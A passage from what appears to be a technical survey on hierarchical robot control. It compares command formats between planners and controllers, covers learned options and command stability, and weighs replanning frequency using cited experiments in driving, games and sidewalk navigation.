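An orchestrator sends text to its workers because they are language models. Robot designers have more choice, because they can build a controller that accepts almost any kind of command. Suppose the household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and put it on the table by the sofa. Its planner could send any of the following:

| Form | Example |
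|---|---|
| Sentence | "Bring the blue cup from the kitchen to the table by the sofa." |
| Typed function call | `fetch(object="cup_2", to="sofa_table", timeout_s=60)` |
| Formal plan | `(go hall kitchen) (pick cup2 kitchen) (go kitchen lounge) (place cup2 lounge)` |
| Program code | `if not sees("cup_2"): open_door("cupboard")`, then `fetch("cup_2", "sofa_table")` |
| Waypoints | (0.0, 0.0), (3.2, 0.5), (5.1, 2.4), in metres from the robot's starting point |
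| Goal image | A generated picture of the blue cup standing on the table by the sofa |
| Latent command | (0.13, −1.72, 0.08, …), 512 numbers in all |

A sentence is easy for people to write and check, but the controller has to interpret it, and most learned controllers were trained on only a narrow range of phrasing. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) addresses this by extracting the recurring sentence patterns from a controller's training data and rewriting each request to fit one. *Atomic Policy* (2026) uses fixed templates such as "grasp the {object} and lift it", which are close to function calls because they have only a few blanks to fill.

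A typed function call gives each detail of a command a name and a type, so ordinary software can reject a call with a missing destination before the robot moves. The list of available functions also limits what the planner can request. Program code adds conditions and loops, so one command can cover several situations, including one where the cup is in the cupboard.

The formal plan in the table is what a solver might produce from a description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, such a description has two parts. The domain defines the possible actions, and the problem lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The action of picking something up might look like this:

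```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?thing ?room)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?room) (in ?thing ?room) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?thing)
               (not (in ?thing ?room)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The robot can pick up the cup only if both are in the same room and the robot's hand is empty. Afterwards, the robot is holding the cup and its hand is no longer empty. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal, in which each action's preconditions are true when that action begins.

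Waypoints and goal images describe places and results without words. The waypoints in the table take the robot to the kitchen but contain no information about the cup, so a controller that received only the waypoints would finish its job whether or not the cup was there. A goal image shows the cup, and a controller can compare the image with the camera's view.

### Readability and detail

People can read the first six forms, with varying effort, but not the latent command. Its advantage is capacity. Ten tokens from a 100,000-word vocabulary carry at most

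$$10 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 166 \text{ bits}$$

while 512 sixteen-bit numbers carry up to $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits, about 49 times as much. Specifying a gripper's position to the nearest millimetre inside a one-metre cube, plus three angles to the nearest degree, takes about 55 bits. Ten tokens could therefore encode about three gripper poses. The latent command could encode nearly 150, or three seconds of movement at 50 poses a second.

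These are upper limits, and ordinary sentences fall far below theirs. "Pick up the blue cup" doesn't specify where the fingers should go, how hard they should squeeze or when they should close. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe the same trade-off between readability and detail in their survey of robot planners. Text carries little about pose and nothing about contact or timing. A goal image adds the layout of the scene, including which objects should touch, but not force or timing. A latent command can carry all of this, but people can't easily read it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. For example, a paper cup can look much like a stoneware one in a picture.

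Extra capacity is useful only if the controller acts on it. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that could pick up either of two cubes. The same controller received the choice of cube either in words or as a short latent vector. Each format was scored by how much opposite commands changed the robot's choice, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the robot always obeyed). The latent vector scored 0.54 and the words 0.02. The robot grasped successfully more often when it received words (50% against 33%), but its choice of cube hardly depended on the command.

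The comparison favors vectors over words, because Cercola and colleagues had trained the controller to use the vectors. When they gave the language version a similar trained connection, the robot stopped grasping almost entirely, so they could not compare the two on equal terms. Still, the result shows that a controller may ignore a clear sentence.

They explain when this happens with a measure of redundancy:

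$$\tilde{R} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid c)}{\ln m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible decisions, and $H(y \mid c)$ is a predictor's remaining uncertainty about the decision $y$ when it sees only the information $c$ that the controller already has. With two identical cubes and no other clue, $H = \ln 2$ and $\tilde{R} = 0$, so the command is the only guide. If the scene always reveals the correct decision, $\tilde{R} = 1$ and the command adds no information. Cercola and colleagues changed only the training demonstrations to make the decision harder to guess from the scene, and the effect of the command rose from 0.19 to 0.65.

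This latent command is also less opaque than most. A person can't read the vector, but they can control the one choice in it that matters, which is the choice of cube. They name the cube they want, and a small classifier steers the planner towards vectors that represent it. This raised the share of runs that followed the request from 48% to 94%.

### Planning directly or through a solver

If the planner is a language model, it can write the steps itself or write a PDDL problem and leave the steps to a solver. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a robot arm that takes spoken instructions. In one version, the language model wrote a list of subtasks. In the other, engineers had written the PDDL domain by hand, the language model wrote the problem, and the solver Fast Downward found the plan.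 In both versions, a second language-model agent turned the steps into calls to a fixed set of tools, and conventional software planned the arm's path and avoided collisions.

| 13 tasks, 65 trials | Direct | PDDL and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 91% |
| Time per step | 7.20 s | 6.83 s |
| Tokens | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |

The PDDL version failed when the language model made a syntax error, because the solver can't use a malformed file. The direct version had no failures and better handled abstract instructions that are hard to express in PDDL, but nothing proves that its steps will work in the order given. If the language model specifies an impossible goal, the solver finds no plan and the arm doesn't move, whereas a direct planner may write a plausible list of steps anyway. The direct planner doesn't seem to have made this mistake on any of the 13 tasks. The two versions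 differ by at most six failed runs, and the difference in speed is too small to matter on a robot that needs seven seconds per step.

Sangchai and colleagues conclude that a readable plan between the language model and the robot is essential for preventing invented actions. Their experiment can't establish this, because both versions they tested included such a plan.

The solver also guarantees only that the plan is correct for the problem as written. If the language model writes `cup3` where the user meant `cup2`, the solver will produce a valid plan for fetching the wrong cup. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which most PDDL from language models was syntactically valid, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning. Those figures come from older models, but *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that syntax was not the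 main difficulty. Syntax errors probably stood out in the robot study because the hand-written domain left the model with less to get wrong.

Solvers can run out of time as problems grow, as happened in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026). Language models have also become better at planning without a solver, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that they rival the best symbolic planners. For a four-step errand, having the language model write the plan itself is simpler and seems to work at least as well. A solver is worth using when engineers can write down the rules once and breaking one would have serious consequences.

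### Commands that a controller learns

So far, people have decided what each command means. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the controller learns its routines by trial and error, and the planner learns when to use them. The standard definition of such a routine comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who call it an option. It has three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

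- $I$ is the set of situations in which the option may start.
- $\pi$ is the policy, which chooses an action in each situation while the option runs.
- $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

In their example, "open the door" can start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open. $I$ resembles a precondition in PDDL, but $\beta$ is not quite the same as an effect, because an option can also stop when something has gone wrong. An option for docking with a battery charger might stop when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight. The planner therefore can't assume that an option succeeded because it ended. Adding a time limit means extending the basic definition so that $\beta$ depends on how long the option has been running as well as on the current situation.

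An engineer can write all three parts by hand, or an algorithm can learn some of them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes how a single network can hold many options as a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, which chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ according to an identifier $z$. The identifier need not mean anything to a person. The planner has ten commands if $z$ is a whole number from 1 to 10, or a continuous range of them if $z$ is a vector, in which case similar vectors can produce similar behaviour.

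### Keeping the meaning of a command fixed

When both layers learn at once, the effect of a command can change during training. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a simulated four-legged robot. Suppose that early in training the planner commands the robot to move 2 m forward, but the controller manages only 0.5 m. The planner's stored experience then records that this command moves the robot 0.5 m. Once the controller has learned to walk, the same command moves the robot 2 m, and the stored experience is misleading. Discarding old experience would solve this but make learning much slower.

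Their system, HIRO, uses two remedies. The first is to define commands in terms of the world. A command $g_t$ is a desired change in the position of the robot's body and limbs, and the controller's reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the current position and $s_{t+1}$ the next one. The closer the robot gets to the requested position, the higher the reward. Earlier systems had expressed goals in a learned code, and HIRO did substantially better without one.

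The second remedy is to relabel old experience. The algorithm looks for a command $\tilde{g}$ that would make today's controller $\mu$ repeat the recorded actions $a_i$, by maximising

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde{g}_i) \rVert^2$$

It tries ten candidates: the original command, the movement the robot actually made, and eight random variations on that movement. In the example, it would probably replace "2 m forward" with something near "0.5 m forward", which makes the old record accurate again. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) takes a simpler approach and replaces the command with the position the robot reached. The planner then learns as if the controller always carried out every command exactly.

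Latent commands are harder to interpret because they can't be compared with a position in the world. Figure trained the planner and controller in the first version of its humanoid system together. According to Figure's *Helix*, corrections to the controller's movements passed back through the latent vector into the planner. Both layers could therefore adjust to each other, and the vector could take on whatever meaning reduced the error. This is good for performance, but engineers can't then retrain one layer and assume that it will still work with the other.

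One way to prevent this is to freeze the controller. In *LCLA* (2026), a navigation system's controller learns first and stays fixed, while the vision side learns to produce latent vectors that the controller can already use. Engineers can later replace the vision side, provided that the new one produces similar vectors. The match doesn't have to be perfect. Success stayed at 100% with random noise of standard deviation 1.0 added to the vectors, and fell to 88% at 2.0 and 75.5% at 3.0.

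However, freezing can also reduce success. *VITA* (2025) reports that on a needle-threading task, learning a code for actions in advance and then freezing it led to much lower success than learning everything together. Robot data are scarce, so the frozen code was poor and could not improve afterwards. *ELA* (2026) describes a compromise for a system that learns its commands from video. Training everything in a single step made the commands collapse, so that they no longer captured the differences between movements. *ELA* instead alternates between freezing the planner while the commands' meaning changes and freezing the meaning while the planner learns to use the commands.

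Designers can also tie a latent command to something outside both layers. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) adds a training objective that keeps a controller's internal features close to a frozen model's encoding of the written instruction. In *Dream What I Can* (2026), goal images are the only link between the layers. The planner learns from video alone and the controller learns separately, so training can't turn the images into a private code between them. An image of a cup on a table keeps its meaning when either layer is retrained.

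### How much to put into one command

Nachum and colleagues note that an algorithm that learns options often ends up with ones that stop after every step, so the planner makes every decision, or with a single option that runs for the entire task, so the controller does. Designers who choose the commands themselves face milder versions of both problems.

If commands are too coarse, the planner can't use them to correct the controller. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a hammer on a towel but grasps a toy mushroom instead. A VLM planner can see the mistake, but if it can only send subtasks, it can do little except repeat "reach for the hammer", and the arm goes back to the mushroom. A planner with finer commands can send "move right and up to the hammer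 handle".

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues therefore trained a VLA to accept commands at several levels of detail: whole tasks, subtasks, single motions such as "move left", paths for the gripper, and points in the camera image. All of these are text, some with coordinates, so people can read even the commands that specify exact positions. The robot completed nearly every task when the planner was a person who had to wait at least two seconds between commands. The best level depended on the task. Points and paths worked best with objects the VLA couldn't recognise by name, and single motions worked best when the task depended on where things were. Whole tasks and subtasks were not the best choice in any category, though they were reliable for familiar steps.

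A less obvious problem with coarse commands is that the controller may learn to ignore them. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 20 household tasks in a simple grid world, with instructions ranging from "clean the shoes" to single steps such as soaking a rag. When agents were trained and tested at the same level of detail, success was high with fine instructions, lowest with medium ones, and higher again with coarse ones. The recovery is misleading because a coarse instruction is easy to guess from the scene, so the agents had learned to rely mostly on what they saw. Removing the instructions lowered success by 36.3 percentage points for agents trained on fine ones, but by only 20.0 for those trained on coarse ones. This is the redundancy that Cercola and colleagues measured, and it would matter whenever a user wanted something other than what the scene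 suggests.

The agents also had trouble when the level of detail changed. The table shows success rates by instruction difficulty, measured as the number of facts the agent has to track at once. To soak the rag, the agent has to track three facts: it is holding the rag, it is at the sink, and the tap is on.

| Instructions in training | 0 facts | 1 fact | 2 facts | 3 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
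| Fine only | 34.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Coarse only | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 22.9% |
| Mostly fine, some of each | 50.2% | 53.3% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Mostly coarse, some of each | 55.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 37.1% |

Agents trained only on fine instructions were almost helpless without them. Mixed training worked best at every level and made the agents attend more to the instructions. The grid world has no motors or slipping objects, so the exact numbers won't carry over to real robots. But *FineVLA* (2026) also found that training on detailed instructions didn't reduce a VLA's success at whole tasks. In simulation, it raised success by 1.4 to 8.1 points.

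Fine commands cause trouble while the robot is running, because the planner has to supply all the detail. GPT-4 had to do this in TypeFly when it misjudged the detour around the chair. More recently, Zhang and Deng describe GPT-6 Astra writing programs that directly set the positions of a robot's hand. Astra ranked first among publicly available systems on tasks it had not trained for, with a success rate of about 22%. Each call takes tens of seconds, so if an object starts to slip, the robot doesn't respond until the next round of reasoning. Letting Astra hand familiar movements to a VLA roughly doubled success in some cases.

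The planner's speed sets a lower limit on the size of a command, because an arm that finishes a small movement early has to wait for the planner. The controller's ability sets the upper limit, since a subgoal that it can't reach before the next command arrives gives the planner little to learn from. Between these limits, the best size can change from one step to the next. In one of Chen, Bhatia and colleagues' trials, the planner used a point in the image to bring the gripper above a banana on a cluttered table. Once the gripper was in place, the planner sent "grasp the banana" and left the finger movements to the controller.

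## How often should the planner update its commands?

A planner that sends "grasp the banana" can wait longer before its next command than one that sends "move left", but every command eventually goes out of date. Infrequent updates leave the controller following stale commands much of the time, while frequent updates use more computation and can make the agent's behaviour waver.

The less obvious problem with frequent replanning is wavering. Suppose the household robot can reach the kitchen along the hallway or through the living room, and the two routes are almost equally long. The planner estimates both lengths from noisy sensor data, so the estimates shift by half a metre each time. If it replans every second and always picks the route that looks shorter, the robot may repeatedly turn round in the doorway. The robot would get the cup sooner if the planner kept to one choice for 20 s,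 even if it chose the longer route.

Many designers have the planner update its commands at a fixed rate, such as the 0.5 Hz of TypeGo's scheduler. They can also let events trigger updates, or accept that commands will be out of date and limit the harm this causes.

### The cost and benefit of a new plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat replanning as a purchase that an agent should make only when the benefit exceeds the cost. They define the benefit, or planning advantage, as

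$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the information the agent has at time $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its current plan, $p_t$ is a new one, and $V$ is the expected reward from following a given plan from now on. The formula averages over possible new plans because a language model may write a different one each time. The result is negative if new plans are worse on average than the current one.

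The cost has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

$C_{\text{tokens}}$ is proportional to the length of the plan. $C_{\text{latency}}$ is whatever the agent loses while the planner computes. $C_{\text{noise}}$ is the cost of instability, which they model as

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k\, f_p\, (1 - \bar{Q}_p)$$

where $f_p$ is how often the agent replans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and $k$ is a constant. An agent that replans at every step ($f_p = 1$) with plans of quality 0.5 pays $0.5k$. Replanning at every fourth step reduces this to $0.125k$. With plans of quality 0.9, however, the agent could replan at every step and pay only $0.1k$. A good planner can therefore afford to replan more often than a poor one.

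These formulas help designers think about the problem, but they don't tell them how often a particular robot's planner should update its commands. Paglieri and colleagues never measured $k$ or $\bar{Q}_p$, and their agents don't compute the planning advantage while they run.

Replanning usually helps more as the plan gets older, because the world moves away from what the planner assumed. How fast this happens depends on the surroundings, the plan's initial accuracy, and its level of detail, since coarse plans stay valid longer.

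### Two experiments that disagree

Paglieri and colleagues tested different intervals in Crafter, a survival game on a two-dimensional grid. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures, and can unlock 22 achievements. They used Llama-3.3-70B without further training and played 100 games with each setting:

| New plan | Score (maximum 1) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
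| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

An agent that planned at every step used more than three times as much compute as one that planned at every fourth step, and it performed worse. It did only slightly better than an agent that never planned. These differences are small, though, since a gap of 0.030 is about two thirds of one achievement.

An intermediate interval between plans also worked best in a graph search, where the agent moves from node to node looking for a target and sees only nearby nodes. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the node it had left two steps earlier, as the robot in the doorway does. Agents that planned at every step did this most, but agents that never planned also did it often. This suggests that a plan makes behaviour steadier if the agent sticks to it for a while.

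The best interval differed between models. In the graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Some of the harm in Crafter was unrelated to wavering and arose because Gemini sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning.

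Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, found the opposite in BabyAI, another grid world, where an agent follows instructions to find objects and go through doors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a plan and revise it after every action, then made the trained model revise less often. The last column is the number of steps divided by the interval.

| Plan revised | Success | Steps per task | Revisions per task |
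|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 | about 16 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.57% | 18.2 | about 9 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.28% | 24.5 | about 5 |

The agent that revised every step wrote about three times as many plans as the one that revised every five steps, but it needed 36% fewer steps. On a physical robot, where each step takes time and battery power, that could easily be worth the extra computation.

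The most likely reason for the disagreement is training. Lu and colleagues trained their model only with plans that were one step old, so it had not learned to follow older ones. Their results support this explanation. The same base model scored 59.74 on BabyAI after ordinary reinforcement learning without plans, which is better than the planning model scored with a revision every five steps. An old plan was therefore worse for it than no plan. In Crafter, Llama-3.3-70B had no special training for any interval, and a plan up to four steps old still helped.

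The plans also differed in how specific they were. Lu and colleagues' planner recommended a specific action for each step, so a single locked door can make the remaining actions useless. In Crafter, the planner wrote a high-level plan in ordinary language, which stays useful for longer. BabyAI tasks are also short, and five steps is nearly a third of a 16-step task.

The planners also differ in how they revise their plans. Lu and colleagues' planner keeps the steps that the agent has already taken and edits the rest of its previous plan. The Crafter planner could see its previous plan but was instructed to make a plan for completing the task, which gives it more opportunity to change direction. If each revision is a small edit, frequent replanning should cause little instability. Neither experiment separates these explanations. Separating them would require training the same model at each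 interval, with the same kind of plan, and comparing the results.

Paglieri and colleagues then tried to let the agent decide when to plan. Models prompted to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 games in which the larger model had replanned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, then trained it with reinforcement learning in Crafter. The small model then scored 0.387, slightly above the large model's best result, while generating 85% fewer tokens. A version trained in the same two stages but without plans scored 0.298.

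The agent needed the fine-tuning stage to benefit from planning. With reinforcement learning alone, an agent that could plan scored 0.210, while one that couldn't scored 0.274. The fine-tuned agent wrote fewer and shorter plans as its training went on, but its timing was still far from perfect. According to a language model that Paglieri and colleagues used as a judge, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither finished the remaining 39% or so nor had a clear reason to drop them.

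### Updating when the situation calls for it

In *ASSCG*, Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small network to decide when the planner in a simulated car should update its commands. They started from an existing system, AsyncDriver, in which a language model with 13 billion parameters (the planner) sends guidance to a fast driving network (the controller). The guidance is a vector that stays in a buffer until the planner replaces it.

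At every frame, the gate chooses one of three actions. "Query" calls the planner and refreshes the buffer, "cache" reuses the buffered guidance, and "drop" replaces the guidance with zeros for that frame, so the controller drives without it. The gate bases its choice on a summary of the scene, how similar that summary is to the buffered guidance, and the time since the last query. It also has a memory of earlier frames and takes about 0.02 s to run.

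Ang and colleagues first ran each training scene with eight fixed schedules, from a query at every frame to none at all, and trained the gate to imitate whichever schedule had scored best. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$r_t = \gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t - \lambda\,[\text{query}]$$

where $\Phi_t$ measures how safely, legally and comfortably the car is driving at frame $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount close to 1, and the last term charges $\lambda$ for each query. The car earns a separate reward for progress at the end. With $\lambda = 0.001$, querying at all 150 frames of a scene would cost 0.15, against a driving score that runs from 0 to 1.

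They tested the gate on difficult scenes from nuPlan, a closed-loop driving benchmark with a score out of 100:

| When the car queries the planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 62.05 |
| At random, with the gate's mix of actions | 62.79 |
| First frame only | 63.71 |
| Every fifth frame | 64.27 |
| Every frame | 65.00 |
| Gate without the "drop" action | 66.71 |
| Full gate | 67.28 |

The full gate queried the planner on about 19% of frames, almost the same rate as the schedule that queried it every fifth frame, and both averaged 0.32 s per frame. The gate's three-point lead therefore comes from better timing and from ignoring some of the guidance. The random schedule also shows that timing matters, since it used the right mix of actions at the wrong times and did hardly better than having no planner.

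The car drove better with fewer queries than with one at every frame because the planner's guidance is sometimes bad, a problem that more frequent updates can't solve. Ang and colleagues describe a drive along a straight road in which new queries during the first 25 frames would have changed almost nothing, while guidance during the next 15 did harm. The gate queried the planner only three times and avoided a collision that the car had when it queried at every frame. Over the whole test, the gate dropped the guidance on 12% of frames.

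The best fixed interval also varied with the type of scene, from querying every frame when the car was behind a long vehicle to never querying in scenes with strong sideways acceleration. The choice made little difference in scenes with strong sideways acceleration, where never querying scored 63.02 and querying every frame scored 62.89. It mattered much more when the car set off straight through traffic lights, where querying every 50 frames scored 70.99, compared with 64.86 for every frame.

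If engineers could set the best fixed interval for each of the 14 scene types in advance, the average score would be about 66.6. So most of the gate's gain over constant querying could come from recognising the scene type, and a smaller part from reacting to changes within the scene. The exact number of queries seems less important. When Ang and colleagues halved the penalty per query, the gate called the planner about every two frames instead of every five, and the score stayed at 67.25. When they doubled it, the interval grew to eight frames and the score fell to 65.61.

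Their test of slow answers used an unrealistically short delay. Delaying every query's result by three frames lowered the score only to 66.76, but three frames are 0.3 s of simulated driving, and a frame with a query took about 0.8 s to process on their hardware.

Training a gate like this takes thousands of simulated frames. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses surprise as a simpler trigger. Its agent plays Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A language model chooses skills for one cook, such as chopping or washing up, and ordinary code carries them out. The other cook is a program with its own preferences, and it can change jobs at any time. If it starts washing up while the agent is on its way to the sink, the agent's trip is wasted.

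The agent can see what its partner does but not which skill it is using, so it keeps a probability for each skill $\psi$ and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l} \pi(a_l \mid \psi)$$

Here $b_{t'}(\psi)$ is the earlier probability, and $\pi(a_l \mid \psi)$ is the chance that a cook using skill $\psi$ would take the observed action $a_l$. Before each update, the agent also checks how well its current best guess explains the partner's recent actions. Suppose the guess is "chopping" and the partner takes three steps towards the sink, each of which a chopping cook would take with probability 0.2. The combined probability is $0.2^3 = 0.008$. If that is below a set threshold, the agent treats the actions as contradicting its guess.

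The agent has to check for surprise before it updates its best guess. After the update, the guess might already be "washing up", which explains the steps well, so the agent would not register a surprise.

A single odd movement could still set off a needless replan, so Goel and colleagues added further conditions. The old guess must have been both stable and confident, the agent must be partway through a skill, and some time must have passed since the last interruption. They compared this trigger with replanning every ten steps. Each cell gives the average reward, with the number of replans per game in brackets:

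| Kitchen and partner's preferred jobs | Replan on surprise | Replan every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) |
| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51.0) |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (66.9) |
| Ring, chopping and cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76.3) |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) |

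In the first row, the agent earned about as much with 2 replans as with 43. Rewards vary widely between games (the 1,533 reward has a standard deviation of 410), so small differences in the table mean little. The second row is an exception, because the fixed schedule earned about 50% more. In a third kitchen, where neither cook can finish a dish alone, every version earned less than 20, and the timing of replans made no practical difference.

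Using another language model to decide whether to replan was no more efficient. In the first row's setting, that model triggered 119 replans per game and the agent earned 1,480.

Goel and colleagues also show that an agent can have the right information and still act unhelpfully. They compared their agent, which replans on surprise, with ProAgent, a similar planner that doesn't. In the open kitchen, the two identified the partner's skill with 79% and 78% accuracy. But even when ProAgent identified it correctly, it chose or continued an unhelpful skill in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for their agent. In the first row's setting, their agent earned 1,190 when the planner could read the probabilities but surprise could not interrupt a skill, and 1,405 when surprise could interrupt a skill but the planner could not read the probabilities.

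An event trigger responds only to the events its designers chose. This one monitors the partner, so it would not activate if a pan caught fire while the partner behaved as expected. A fixed schedule doesn't require designers to anticipate events. A sensible compromise is to replan whenever the trigger activates and also after some maximum interval, which would add only a few calls per game.

### Making use of old advice

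Better timing reduces the number of calls to the planner, but each answer still arrives late. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He et al., 2026) describes a delivery robot that keeps moving along the sidewalk while it waits for the planner. Its controller is a neural network that can propose and score 64 paths 5 to 20 times a second, with each path covering the next 4 s. The paths are usually drivable, but the network often ranks them badly at junctions or near pedestrians, and may give the top score to one that leads onto the grass.

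The planner is an off-the-shelf VLM. It receives the camera image with the 18 highest-scoring paths drawn on it as numbered lines, and replies with the number of the best one or an instruction to stop. On the robot, each answer takes 1.5 to 3 s to arrive over a mobile network. By then the robot has moved, and the controller has produced a new set of paths.

Peng and colleagues therefore use the old choice to adjust the scores of the new paths. The software first works out where the chosen path lies relative to the robot's current position and removes the part the robot has already passed. It then measures the average distance between what remains and each new path, and computes

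$$S_{\text{fused}} = S - \lambda\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\, \frac{d}{d_{\text{scale}}}$$

where $S$ is the controller's own score, $d$ is that distance, $\Delta t$ is the age of the advice, and $\lambda$ and $d_{\text{scale}}$ set how strongly the advice counts. The time constant $\tau$ is typically 3 to 5 s. The robot takes the path with the highest result.

For example, suppose the controller gives a path across the grass 0.50 and a path along the sidewalk 0.40, and the VLM has chosen the sidewalk. The grass path is on average 1.2 m from the VLM's choice and the new sidewalk path 0.2 m. Take $\tau = 4$ s, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $d_{\text{scale}} = 1$ m. When the advice is 2 s old, its weight is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the scores are

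$$\text{grass: } 0.50 - 0.2 \times 0.61 \times 1.2 \approx 0.35$$
$$\text{sidewalk: } 0.40 - 0.2 \times 0.61 \times 0.2 \approx 0.38$$

The robot stays on the sidewalk. If the distances don't change, the advice's weight falls below one half after about 2.8 s, and the robot would then follow the controller's original preference onto the grass.

To avoid this, the robot needs new advice before the old advice fades. It sends the VLM a new image every second without waiting for earlier answers, and uses the answer to the most recent image that has one. The advice is between $L$ and $L + 1/f$ old, which is 1.5 to 2.5 s on a good connection and 3 to 4 s on a bad one. With $\tau = 4$ s, its weight falls from about 0.69 at 1.5 s to 0.37 at 4 s. In the example, a bad connection would put the robot on the grass, so engineers have to choose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to suit the slowest likely answers.

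The VLM's advice helps only in some scenes. On about 2,000 recorded scenes that Peng and colleagues selected as difficult, the path the controller rated highest was on average 1.64 m from the one a human operator took. The VLM's choice was 1.16 m away, and the best of the 64 paths was 0.39 m away. On about 3,000 routine scenes, the VLM did worse than the controller. In one, it chose a path suited to a curve when the sidewalk ahead was straight. This is why the robot combines the two sets of preferences instead of always using the VLM's choice.

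The figure of 1.16 m also comes from a model that was too slow for the robot. Gemini 3 Flash took a median of 8.1 s to answer, twice as long as the paths last. Peng and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the robot, which took 1.7 s and had an average error of 1.21 m. Getting an answer almost five times as fast is worth the 5 cm loss of accuracy.

In simulation, the robot reached its destination in more than 80% of runs even when the VLM's advice was 5 s late. When it instead followed the VLM's old path directly until the next answer came, its success rate fell sharply at delays above 2 s and was near zero at 4 s. However, the simulated VLM always picked the best available path, and the simulator did not reproduce how real scenes change while the robot waits. The runs therefore show that the method works with late advice when the advice is right.

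The tests on five real routes are more informative. A person walked with the robot—or otherwise monitored it—and took over when it was about to leave the sidewalk or hit something:

| How the robot uses the VLM | Takeovers per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.49 |
| Follows its old path until the next answer | 8.15 |
| Takes the new path closest to its choice | 1.74 |
| Adds fading advice to the scores | 1.31 |
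| Blends fading advice as probabilities | 0.87 |

Following old paths directly was worse than using no VLM. Most of the improvement came from translating the VLM's choice into a fresh path, which halved the takeovers even without fading. The version in the last row did best. It converts both sets of preferences into probabilities before mixing them, which limits the VLM's share however large $\lambda$ is. With only five routes, though, the difference between 1.31 and 0.87 may not hold elsewhere.

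### Fresh control with older context

The sidewalk robot uses a hand-written formula to discount old advice, but a controller can also learn to do this. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LMDrive, a system that drives in the CARLA simulator by following instructions such as "turn left at the next junction". LMDrive's 7-billion-parameter model reprocesses its whole visual history each time it runs. With 40 frames of history this takes 89 ms, but the simulator needs a command every 50 ms, so LMDrive runs the model on every second step and repeats the previous command in between.

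Li and colleagues' version, FastSlow-LMDrive, leaves the large model unchanged and adds a controller with 337 million parameters. The large model now processes one new frame every 0.2 s (5 Hz) and stores the results in a cache, much like AutoMoT's slow part. The controller reads the cache and the current camera image at every step (20 Hz). This takes 32 ms, however long the history is.

During training, Li and colleagues hid a random number of the most recent frames from the cache, so the controller learned to fill the gap from the current image. Its average error on recorded drives was 0.031 m, compared with 0.037 m for a controller trained only on an up-to-date cache.

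They then had it drive 32 short routes. To separate the effect of the new controller from the effect of fresher commands, they also ran the new controller at LMDrive's 10 Hz, repeating every command once:

| System | New commands | Route completion | Infraction score (1 is best) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 10 Hz | 37.0 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
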